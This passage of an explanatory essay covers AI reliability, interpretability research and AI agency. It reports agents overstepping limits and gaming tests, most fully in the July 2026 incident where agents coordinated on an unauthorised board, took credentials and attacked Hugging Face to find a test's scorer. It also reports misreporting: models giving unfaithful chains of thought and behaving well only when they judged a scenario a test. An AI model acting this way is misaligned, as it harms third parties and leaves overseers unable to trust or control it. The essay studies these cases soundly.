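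Ordinary users face a milder version of the same problem when they see a model do one thing well and have to guess what else it can do. Such guesses work tolerably well for people, since someone who can solve a differential equation can also add two fractions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) tested whether they work for language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed people how a person or a model had answered one question, asked them to judge how it would do on another, and collected almost 19,000 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. They then worked out which questions people would give to which models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would give them, because their good answers had persuaded people to trust them with questions that they then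 got wrong.

Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that models did better on questions people considered easy, but could not be trusted completely at any level of difficulty. Newer models sometimes failed at simple questions while solving hard ones. Older models had often avoided questions they could not answer, whereas newer ones gave plausible wrong answers, and people who checked those answers often missed the errors. The study covered models from 2024 and earlier, and simple mistakes have become rarer since. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate.

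A model's own confidence ratings give limited help in identifying which of its answers are wrong. The Princeton team asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Recent models have become better at estimating their average success, so that tasks rated 80 succeed about 80 per cent of the time. To test whether the ratings also separated individual successes from failures, the team measured the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Pure guessing would give 0.5, and the 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent, which solved 80 per cent of its tasks, scored 0.54, so its ratings were almost useless for deciding which answers to check. On GAIA, newer models have mostly become worse at separating successes from failures.

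### Counterparts in earlier machines

Some earlier machines also produced outputs that could not be predicted individually. Britain has used a machine called ERNIE to draw the winning numbers of its Premium Bonds since 1957, and its designers deliberately built in chance, as the designers of chatbots do. Steam boiler failures could be predicted only on average. Nobody could say which boiler would burst next, though owners could learn from experience how often boilers did.

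The inconsistency of agents has a partial counterpart in the missiles of the mid-twentieth century. Engineers knew that a missile with hundreds of parts would often fail even if each part was very dependable. Their rule, named after the German engineer Robert Lusser, was to multiply the reliabilities of the parts, the same calculation that gives 37 per cent over 100 steps. But engineers could usually trace a missile's failure to a faulty part, which they could test and replace, whereas an agent may fail at a task it completed the day before even though none of its parts has changed.

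Language models are less like steam engines when it comes to new abilities. A mill owner who bought a larger steam engine got more power, perhaps with less coal, and could work out roughly how much more. The larger engine did not gain new kinds of abilities. The surprises came from the uses people found for it, as with the printing press. A language model's general performance improves about as regularly as a steam engine's did, but developers still have to test the model to find out which new tasks it can do.

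Unforeseen generalisation has hardly any counterpart among machines, and its closest precedent is in animal breeding. In 1959 Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues began an experiment in Siberia, breeding foxes only for tameness. Over the generations, some of the foxes also had floppy ears and patches of white fur. Later researchers traced some of these traits to the fur farms that the foxes came from, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it once seemed. Still, breeders have long known that selecting for one trait can change others, and they check the whole animal before breeding from it again. Developers who retrain a model for one narrow purpose have the same reason to test everything else it does.

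## How far people can understand what happens inside a model

Developers can print out every parameter of a language model, replay any answer and record each number the network computed. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can get such access to a living brain. But people mostly don't know what these numbers mean.

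### Four meanings of "understand"

The two sides of the dispute often mean different things by "understand". It can mean knowing how developers designed and trained a model. The company that built the model knows how its layers fit together, what text it was trained on and how the software adjusted its parameters.

Understanding a model can also mean knowing the general principles that make training work, which people know only in part. Models get better at predicting text so regularly that OpenAI could forecast how well GPT-4 would do. In *Epistemology of Generative AI*, a preprint, Levin (2026) objects that such regularities describe how much performance improves without explaining why. Several theories try to explain why networks can handle cases that were not in their training data. One proposed explanation is that training favours simple solutions. According to Sharkey and colleagues,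 none of these theories has yet produced anything that interpretability researchers can readily use.

In a stricter sense, understanding a model means knowing the steps inside the network that led from a particular prompt to a particular answer. For most answers, nobody knows these steps. But someone may still understand a system's behaviour well enough to use it safely, as the owner of a guide dog does without knowing anything about the dog's neurons.

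Amodei's remark that models are grown more than built is about their mechanisms. Farrell and Shalizi concede that the mechanisms are obscure and rely on a general account of training, which they say summarizes what people have written. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that firms will try out a system on minor decisions first depends on observing how the system behaves. Because these are different kinds of understanding, the claims that nobody understands these models and that we understand them well enough may both be true.

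Levin claims that in earlier technological transformations "engineering understanding preceded or accompanied deployment", and that generative AI breaks this pattern. Whether he is right depends on the kind of understanding. Builders of steam engines worked for about a century without the general principles of thermodynamics, but they knew what every valve was for. People know some of the general principles behind language models, but they know the function of almost none of the parts inside them.

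Sharkey and colleagues say that people understand how a network reaches its decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even with inputs nobody has tried, or to achieve some other practical goal. By this definition, a diagram of a network's insides does not show understanding until someone has used it for one of these purposes.

### Why the numbers are hard to read

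Sharkey and colleagues give several reasons not to assume that a model which writes like a person also works like one. Image models have recognised elephants by the texture of their hide more than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Researchers trained a small transformer to do clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. It learned to turn the numbers into waves and combine those, which the researchers worked out only afterwards.

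Such methods are hard to find by examining the network's parts. Each layer contains thousands of units, or neurons, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Most units, and most of the components that carry out attention, respond to several unrelated things rather than only to dogs or only to French verbs, so people can't tell what the network is doing just by checking which parts are active. Whole layers are too coarse to help.

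The leading explanation is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a pattern across many units, and it can fit in more concepts than it has units as long as few of them are active at once. Two units are enough to show how. Suppose three concepts have these patterns:

- dog: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- anger: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network can check for a concept by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adding the results. When only "French" is present, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87. The check for "French" then gives about 1, while the checks for "dog" and "anger" both give −0.5, which the network can filter out because it is negative. The two units together represent three concepts, but neither unit stands for a single concept. If all three concepts are present, their patterns add up to zero and the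 information is lost, so the scheme works only for concepts that seldom appear together.

Larger networks have far more room for patterns. Levin notes that in a space of many dimensions, most directions are almost at right angles to one another, so patterns hardly interfere. With 768 units, about two-thirds of randomly chosen pairs of directions are within roughly 2 degrees of a right angle, compared with fewer than 4 per cent in three-dimensional space. But Levin goes too far when he writes that the coordinates of this space correspond to meaningful qualities such as festivity or animality. If they did, researchers could interpret a network by reading its units one by one, which they generally can't.

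### Splitting activity into features

If concepts are patterns across units, researchers need a way to recover the patterns. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. In its basic form,

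f = max(0, Wx + b)

x′ = Df + c

penalty = |x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here x is the list of activations in one layer for one token, f is the longer list, and x′ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the penalty small. The first part of the penalty grows when the reconstruction is poor, and the second part grows with every entry in f that is above zero, with λ setting the weight of the second part. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder to describe each set of activations with few entries. Researchers call each entry a feature, and they label it by reading the passages of text in which it is most active. If these are all about the Golden Gate Bridge, they label it as a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

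Some features are very precise. Sharkey and colleagues mention one that identified acceptable English sentences more accurately than the official labels in a standard test set. But features also leave information out. In one experiment, researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. More features would reduce the error, but in the extreme case every piece of text would have its own feature, which would explain nothing.

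The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chatbot conversations have one. The method was supposed to find a network's basic units, which should not depend on the choice of text. Sharkey and colleagues add that features describe what goes into and comes out of a mechanism, whereas the mechanism itself is in the parameters. Researchers who had identified every feature would still have to work out how the network computes some features from others.

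In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, a much simpler tool, on the practical task of detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar kinds of text. To make a linear probe, researchers collect a model's activations from harmful and harmless requests and find the single direction that best separates the two groups. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, and later that year it shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards methods it could test on concrete safety problems.

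This was a setback for anyone hoping for a complete account of a network. But probes are also limited, because a probe can find only a concept that somebody has thought to look for, and it may detect something that merely accompanies that concept. Anthropic's researchers, who published their most ambitious use of features the same month, argue that guessing the right hypothesis is often the hardest step and will get harder as models improve.

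### Tracing how features lead to an answer

Their method links features into a diagram called an attribution graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set it out in *Circuit Tracing* and tried it on an 18-layer model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. It works as follows:

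1. Researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to imitate the small neural networks in the model's layers. Putting it in their place gives a "replacement model" that computes with features.
2. For one prompt, they record which features are active. They copy the attention scores from the original model and add correction terms wherever the replacement gives different numbers. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but they show how much is missing.
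3. They calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the score of the token that the model finally produces.
4. They delete weak connections, group features with similar meanings and label the groups.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen one group at a time, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters most, because a graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original. One of the simplest tests used the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph contained a group of features for Texas between Dallas and Austin, although the word "Texas" is not in the text. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is evidence that it was not only recalling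 a memorised sentence. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes in parallel. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had used the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

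Nothing in the graph matched this description. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and to describe addition in separate ways. It learned the description from people's explanations in its training text, while the parallel routes formed because they improved its predictions. The same features also appeared in contexts that don't look like sums. One helped predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a year that follows from the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

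The method has also helped explain invented references like those that ChatGPT gave Kissinger and his co-authors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead the model to say it cannot answer are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. When asked which sport an unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, the model says it doesn't know, because the default stays in place. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the default, even though the model could not name a paper of his. Suppressing the familiarity features strongly enough made the model decline to answer the Karpathy question, and strengthening them for Batkin made it pick a sport seemingly at random.

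Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even then, the graph captures only a small part of what the model is doing. They warn that their published cases are a biased sample of successes, which shows that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are. For example, they found signs that the model picks a rhyme before it starts a line of verse in only about half the poems they examined.

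Each graph also covers only one token, and an answer may have several hundred. A trained researcher needs one or two hours to get a clear overall picture of one graph, and longer to test it. At that rate, explaining every token on one page would take a working month or more.

The method also copies the attention scores without explaining them, so the graphs can show what a model did with a piece of information but not why it attended to that information, which on many prompts is the main thing researchers want to know. Anthropic's researchers have since found a way to trace the scores too, by splitting them into contributions from features, but this makes the graphs even more complicated.

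Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no sign of danger in a model, this would be only slight evidence that the model was safe, because the method has a significant chance of missing a danger.

### Reading words the model has not written

More recent work asks for less than a full mechanism. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model is disposed to say at a given moment, whether or not it goes on to say them. They slightly change the activations in a middle layer and calculate how much this changes the activations in the last layer, for the same token and for later ones. They average the effect over a thousand texts, which gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Then

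scores = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

where h is the list of activations they want to read, norm rescales the result, and U is the table that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into scores for tokens. The average removes effects that are peculiar to a single text. What remains is a ranked list of words.

The method mostly finds concepts the model is working with. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. When they swapped "France" for "China" while the model was answering questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, all four answers changed to the correct ones for China.

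Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these patterns cover a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero. When they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked.

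The lens can reveal things that tests of behaviour miss. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed a company's email and discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model never blackmailed him, so a tester who looked only at behaviour would have passed it. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word, and when the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on classing the situation as a test. Such a model could pass a firm's trial period and still misbehave in real use.

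Gurnee and colleagues also used the patterns to change a model, which comes closer to the practical standard in Sharkey and colleagues' definition. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for them. In later tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score in reports on software work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is an outright lie. When the researchers removed the patterns for words like "honest" and "ethical" that the training had strengthened, the score rose again to 0.22.

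Gurnee and colleagues think the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Its output is a list of words, which shows little about how the model gets from one word to the next. It also misses more than nine-tenths of the internal activity.

Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside checks are valuable. It published a collection of comments, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports that he reproduced some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. In the same collection, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the work a landmark but list many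 ways the model differs from the human brain, such as lacking a body and a lasting memory of events. Dehaene and Naccache are the two neuroscientists whose theory inspired the work. The commentary also compares the addition example to people's accounts of their own thinking. In experiments on "choice blindness", people pick one of two photographs and are then given the other. They often fail to notice the switch and explain why they chose the photograph they were given.

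### Whether a chain of thought gives the real reasons

Much of this work would be unnecessary if a model's chain of thought gave its actual reasoning. The addition example suggests that it may not, though the model gave that explanation after it had answered. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also examined reasoning that comes before the answer, and found three cases.

In the first case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it did. In the second case, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no sign of any calculation in the graph, but their method may have missed one.

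The third case used the same cosine, but in the prompt, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine to make its reasoning arrive at the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to reach the new one. In the square root problem, changing the suggestion did not affect the final result. A reader who saw only the text would have had little reason to trust one chain of thought more than the other.

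Three prompts can show that misleading reasoning exists but not how common it is. Other researchers at Anthropic ran a larger test in 2025. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In these cases, a reader would usually have seen a plausible argument that did not mention the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought in 25 per cent of cases, and in that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

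A model can easily use such hints without writing anything down, but in a long calculation it needs the written text to carry results forward, because its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take before producing a token. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to be informative on problems the model can't solve without it. The work on the Jacobian lens shows that models can do several steps without writing them down, and if they learn to do more, people will learn less from the text. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

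### The aspirin comparison

One reply is that people have always used things they could not explain, such as aspirin. Doctors knew what it did and roughly how much to give long before 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances the body makes when tissue is injured. They understood aspirin's behaviour but not its mechanism, and that was enough to treat millions of patients.

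The aspirin example is weak evidence that opacity is harmless, because one of the drug's dangers went unnoticed for some eighty years even though it was among the most familiar drugs in the world. In the early 1980s, American researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. They found the link by comparing children who fell ill with children who did not, which didn't require understanding the mechanism.

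Aspirin is the same molecule today as in 1899, so what doctors learned about it stayed true and accumulated. Findings about one language model's behaviour, however, may not hold for the model that replaces it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also acted differently in the email scenario because it was a test, which aspirin could not do in a clinical trial.

Regulators approve drugs for particular uses, and an AI system with one narrow job could be approved in a similar way. A hospital could test a program that only sorts X-rays on thousands of cases from its own patients, and keep checking the results, without knowing how the program works. Lindsey and colleagues traced part of how a model reached a medical answer. When they described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, features for the pregnancy complication pre-eclampsia became active and led the model to suggest asking about her eyesight. When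 they suppressed those features, it suggested asking about her appetite, which fitted another diagnosis. They stress that one textbook case does not justify trusting the model's medical advice without an expert. For now, a hospital would learn more from testing a program on its own cases than from this kind of tracing.

### Whether opacity is built in

Some of what people call opacity results from companies' decisions. Companies rarely publish the text they train on, and they let few outsiders examine the activations of their leading models. Both could change without any scientific advance. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), three researchers at Google, distinguish structural consequences of a technology, which follow from its mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on choices. Identical copies were a structural consequence of printing, while the split in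 the Church was contingent, because it also took translators and princes willing to protect the reformers.

They first treat the opacity of language models as structural. An encyclopaedia article has an author who can defend it, whereas a model's statement comes from numbers that reflect the whole training text, and the sources are lost. They then ask whether the opacity might instead result from choices not to invest in interpretability, publish training data or build the means for audits. They leave the question open, and the answer probably depends on what "understand" means.

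Companies could tell outsiders how they trained their models. They could also remedy much of the ignorance about how models behave by paying for more tests and sharing the results. But some of the obscurity of the mechanisms comes from how models are made. Nobody chose the parameters, so there are no designer's notes to consult. Publishing the training text would help researchers find out whether a model had memorised an answer, but it would not have revealed the two routes the model took to 95.

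Developers have some choice even about how readable a model is. Sharkey and colleagues describe attempts to build models that are easier to read, for instance by letting only a few units be active at a time or by removing most of the connections between units. So far many of these models have performed worse than ordinary ones, and some superposition has returned. A company that wants the best model therefore has a reason to accept one that nobody can read. If the loss in performance became small, opacity would be much more of a choice than it is now.

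Another limit is that even if better methods gave researchers a complete and correct account of an answer, it might be too long for anyone to read. The most consistent finding of Lindsey and colleagues was how complex the model is, even when it answers simple questions. They think that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe its mechanisms faithfully, and that any version a person can follow leaves most of them out. Researchers could still search the full account by computer for particular dangers, much as engineers use software to check chip designs that no one person could check by hand.

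## Whether AI agents are still tools

People who call AI a tool usually mean that a person decides what it does, whereas an agent, in the sense that worries Harari, decides at least part of that itself. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several criteria for distinguishing agents from tools, and whether a thermostat, a chess program, a chatbot or a 2026 coding agent counts as an agent depends on which criterion is used.

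### Four tests of agency

Harari's test is whether a machine makes decisions and invents things. A thermostat fails because it switches the heating on and off by a rule its maker chose and invents nothing. Chess programs pass, so machines met this test decades before the first large language model. Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its next move against Kasparov, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and found strategies that surprised grandmasters. A chatbot writes new sentences but decides little except which words to use. A coding agent decides which files to change and may find a repair that no programmer had thought of.

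In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked instead at how people predict what a machine will do. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance assumes that a system has goals and beliefs, and predicts that it will do whatever serves the goals if the beliefs are true. In one of his standard examples, nobody can work out a good chess program's next move by following its circuits, but a strong player can often predict it by looking for the best move. Agency on this view is a matter of degree. The stance also works for a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" it is 17, but it adds nothing for someone who knows how the switch works.

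The stance helps a lot with language models because people can read so little of what happens inside them. Someone who assumes a coding agent is trying to make the tests pass will predict that it will rerun them after each fix, and may also predict that it will delete a test it cannot pass. Goedecke makes this practical argument in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2022), researchers mainly from DeepMind, proposed a causal test for agency. A system is an agent if its rule for turning what it senses into actions would change if those actions had different effects. Suppose someone replaces the heater that a thermostat controls with a cooler. At 17 degrees the thermostat switches the cooler on, the room gets colder, and the cooler stays on. The thermostat's rule hasn't changed, so it is not an agent. But an engineer who knew about the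 cooler would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so the thermostat together with its designer does count as one.

A chess program will choose different moves if someone edits the rules in its code, but it cannot discover a new rule by itself. A chatbot's parameters stay fixed while people use it. It will choose different words if the user says they will have a different effect, but it cannot discover that effect by itself. A coding agent sees the results of its actions. If the command that ran the tests yesterday returns an error today, the agent tries another, so it can adapt to a change without being told about it, at least within one task.

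*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists four properties that make a system more agentic: people tell it what to achieve without specifying how, its actions affect the world without a person in between, it pursues a definite objective, and it makes long series of decisions that depend on one another.

| Test | Thermostat | Chess program | Chatbot | Coding agent, 2026 |
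|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harari: decides and invents | No | Yes, on the board | Invents text, decides little else | Yes |
| Dennett: goals and beliefs help to predict it | Adds nothing to knowing the design | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: would act differently if its actions had different effects | No | If someone edits its rules | If the prompt mentions the change | Yes, within a task |
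| Chan and colleagues: four properties | Direct effects, definite objective | All except direct effects | Mainly loose instructions | All four |

None of these tests separates language models from every earlier machine. A thermostat fails the causal test, but a mechanical mouse from 1950 passes it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built the mouse, called Theseus, which found its way through a maze by trial and error and found a new way after he moved the walls. A coding agent is unusual because it does well on all four tests, does so on almost any task that people can describe in words, and often has access to systems that other people depend on. Each of these is a difference of degree, but together they create a new problem for the agent's owner, who has to tell it which systems to stay out of.

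### The model, the loop and the permissions

Two postgraduate researchers, Osmond and Jego (2026), compared eleven legal and policy frameworks with the technical documentation of six AI companies in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that agency lies in the program around a model, while regulators look for it in the model itself. On their account, even the largest language model has no agency if it only returns text, while a small, old one becomes highly agentic inside a loop that lets it change a database. They also reject degrees of autonomy, arguing that autonomy begins when a system stops answering once and starts to act, observe the result and act again. They therefore object to the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in the European Union's AI Act.

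The causal test gives their argument some support. The same model can run in a chatbot and in a coding agent, and the agent does better on the test because its loop feeds results back to the model. Their view is also practical, since people wrote the loop and the list of permissions, and other people can read and restrict them. But a loop is not enough by itself, because a thermostat also senses, acts and senses again without human input. It also matters how much the part inside the loop can work out, and in an AI agent that part is the model.

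Osmond and Jego add that an agent's purpose cannot become too wide on its own, because its instructions and tools strictly limit it. In their view, if an agent reaches data it does not need, a developer failed to restrict its access. Yet they also hold that developers cannot foresee the steps an agent will take. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a developer who cannot foresee the steps may not know which permissions are dangerous. They published in March 2026, and events that summer tested their claims.

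### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. The test gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. It reports that the instructions allowed each agent to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

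Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's makers estimate that agents cannot break 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs in the intended way, which is hard to establish beforehand. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed after they began exchanging messages.

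They did so on an unauthorised message board, where about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They shared discoveries, divided up work and assigned jobs to one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

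Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but it didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI worked out whose it was on 20 July and announced it the next day.

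### What seemed to drive the agents

Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat, because the agent had inferred that the company might host the test's solutions. Two METR staff and an investigator from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had written and done. They reached a slightly different conclusion, that the attack was mainly a search for information about how the test scored answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

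By then the agents already knew how ExploitGym generates its flags, which they had worked out within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the published paper on the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. They could have submitted the flag and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

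This is a good case for Dennett's stance. An observer who knew only how the scoring really worked would have expected the agents to submit their flags and stop, but someone who had read their messages about scoring could have predicted that they would keep searching.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one noted. Another observed that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking, and concluded that it should continue. A few refused to take part, but METR found that such reservations rarely changed what agents did. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent held back because its instructions did not cover real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

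The evidence on motives has weaknesses. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although agents running that model had joined the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing. The investigators had no time to check the counts of motives carefully. A chain of thought can also leave out the real reason for an answer, as the experiments with hints showed. Here, though, hundreds of agents acted as their written reasons would suggest, which is better evidence than the writing alone.

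### How much depended on the set-up

OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, to see what the models could do. The filters that block dangerous hacking requests were off, and the monitors that read chains of thought did not cover this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, one internal team had seen an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant.

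Afterwards OpenAI measured how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding program that ChatGPT uses. This strongly supports Osmond and Jego, since the model's behaviour changed when the company changed what surrounded it. But some risk remains. If one agent in ten oversteps without the safeguards and one in a thousand with them, the number among 20,000 agents falls from 2,000 to 20. Even a few such agents can matter, since in July a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

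The choice of model may also matter. According to METR, about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. That share alone does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to join in, because it also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

Since the incident, OpenAI has tightened its rules to require monitoring of chains of thought whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. For Astra-class models, which may be more dangerous as hackers, it requires this monitoring whenever they use tools.

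An agent's behavior therefore seems to depend on both the model and its surroundings, though the evidence that the surroundings matter is much stronger. A company can make a model far safer by changing the program around it, but a more capable model may take more work to make equally safe.

### The reading on which agents had aims of their own

On one reading of the July incident, AI systems pursued aims that nobody had given them. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The social media algorithms in Harari's example promoted outrage when nobody had told them not to, but these agents had instructions naming one target and one permitted method.

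How the agents treated one another is harder to explain as cheating. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might help the group. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results would help the rest. METR describes one agent that still had a very large budget for further work. It wrote that going ahead would forfeit its chance, judged that its prospects were already near zero, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational," although it had no score to gain from the sacrifice.

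OpenAI believes the agents learned to cooperate by training in teams, and that this carried over to tasks where they were meant to work alone. It also found that attempts to cheat became more common during one training run, which then reinforced them. If OpenAI is right, the agents' aims came from training, although no person chose them. Similarly, a model trained on insecure code came to give hostile answers about people. One of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot in a personal essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

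Venkatesh Rao, in an essay produced with AI assistance, distinguishes planning, self-organisation and the invention of an ultimate goal, which this reading can conflate. He thinks the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some extent organised themselves, but that no one has shown they invented an ultimate goal of their own. Even the experiments that made agents fail their own tasks were meant to help other agents pass the test. These experiments also count against Harari's claim that agents can acquire a will to survive, because some agents knowingly risked ending their own runs.

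The incident is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, whatever the agents' aims were. They expect firms to discover misbehaviour while testing a system on minor decisions, but here the damage resulted from the testing itself.

### The reading on which it was an accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve there had stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed, and the misled operators cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. He held that good management makes these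 accidents rarer but cannot rule them out.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this to the July incident and offers a precedent. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program meant to measure the size of the network that became the internet. The program had no aims of its own, but a mistake in his code made it spread much faster than he expected and disable some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network. The shock led to the first emergency response team for computers, and the essay expresses hope for something similar now.

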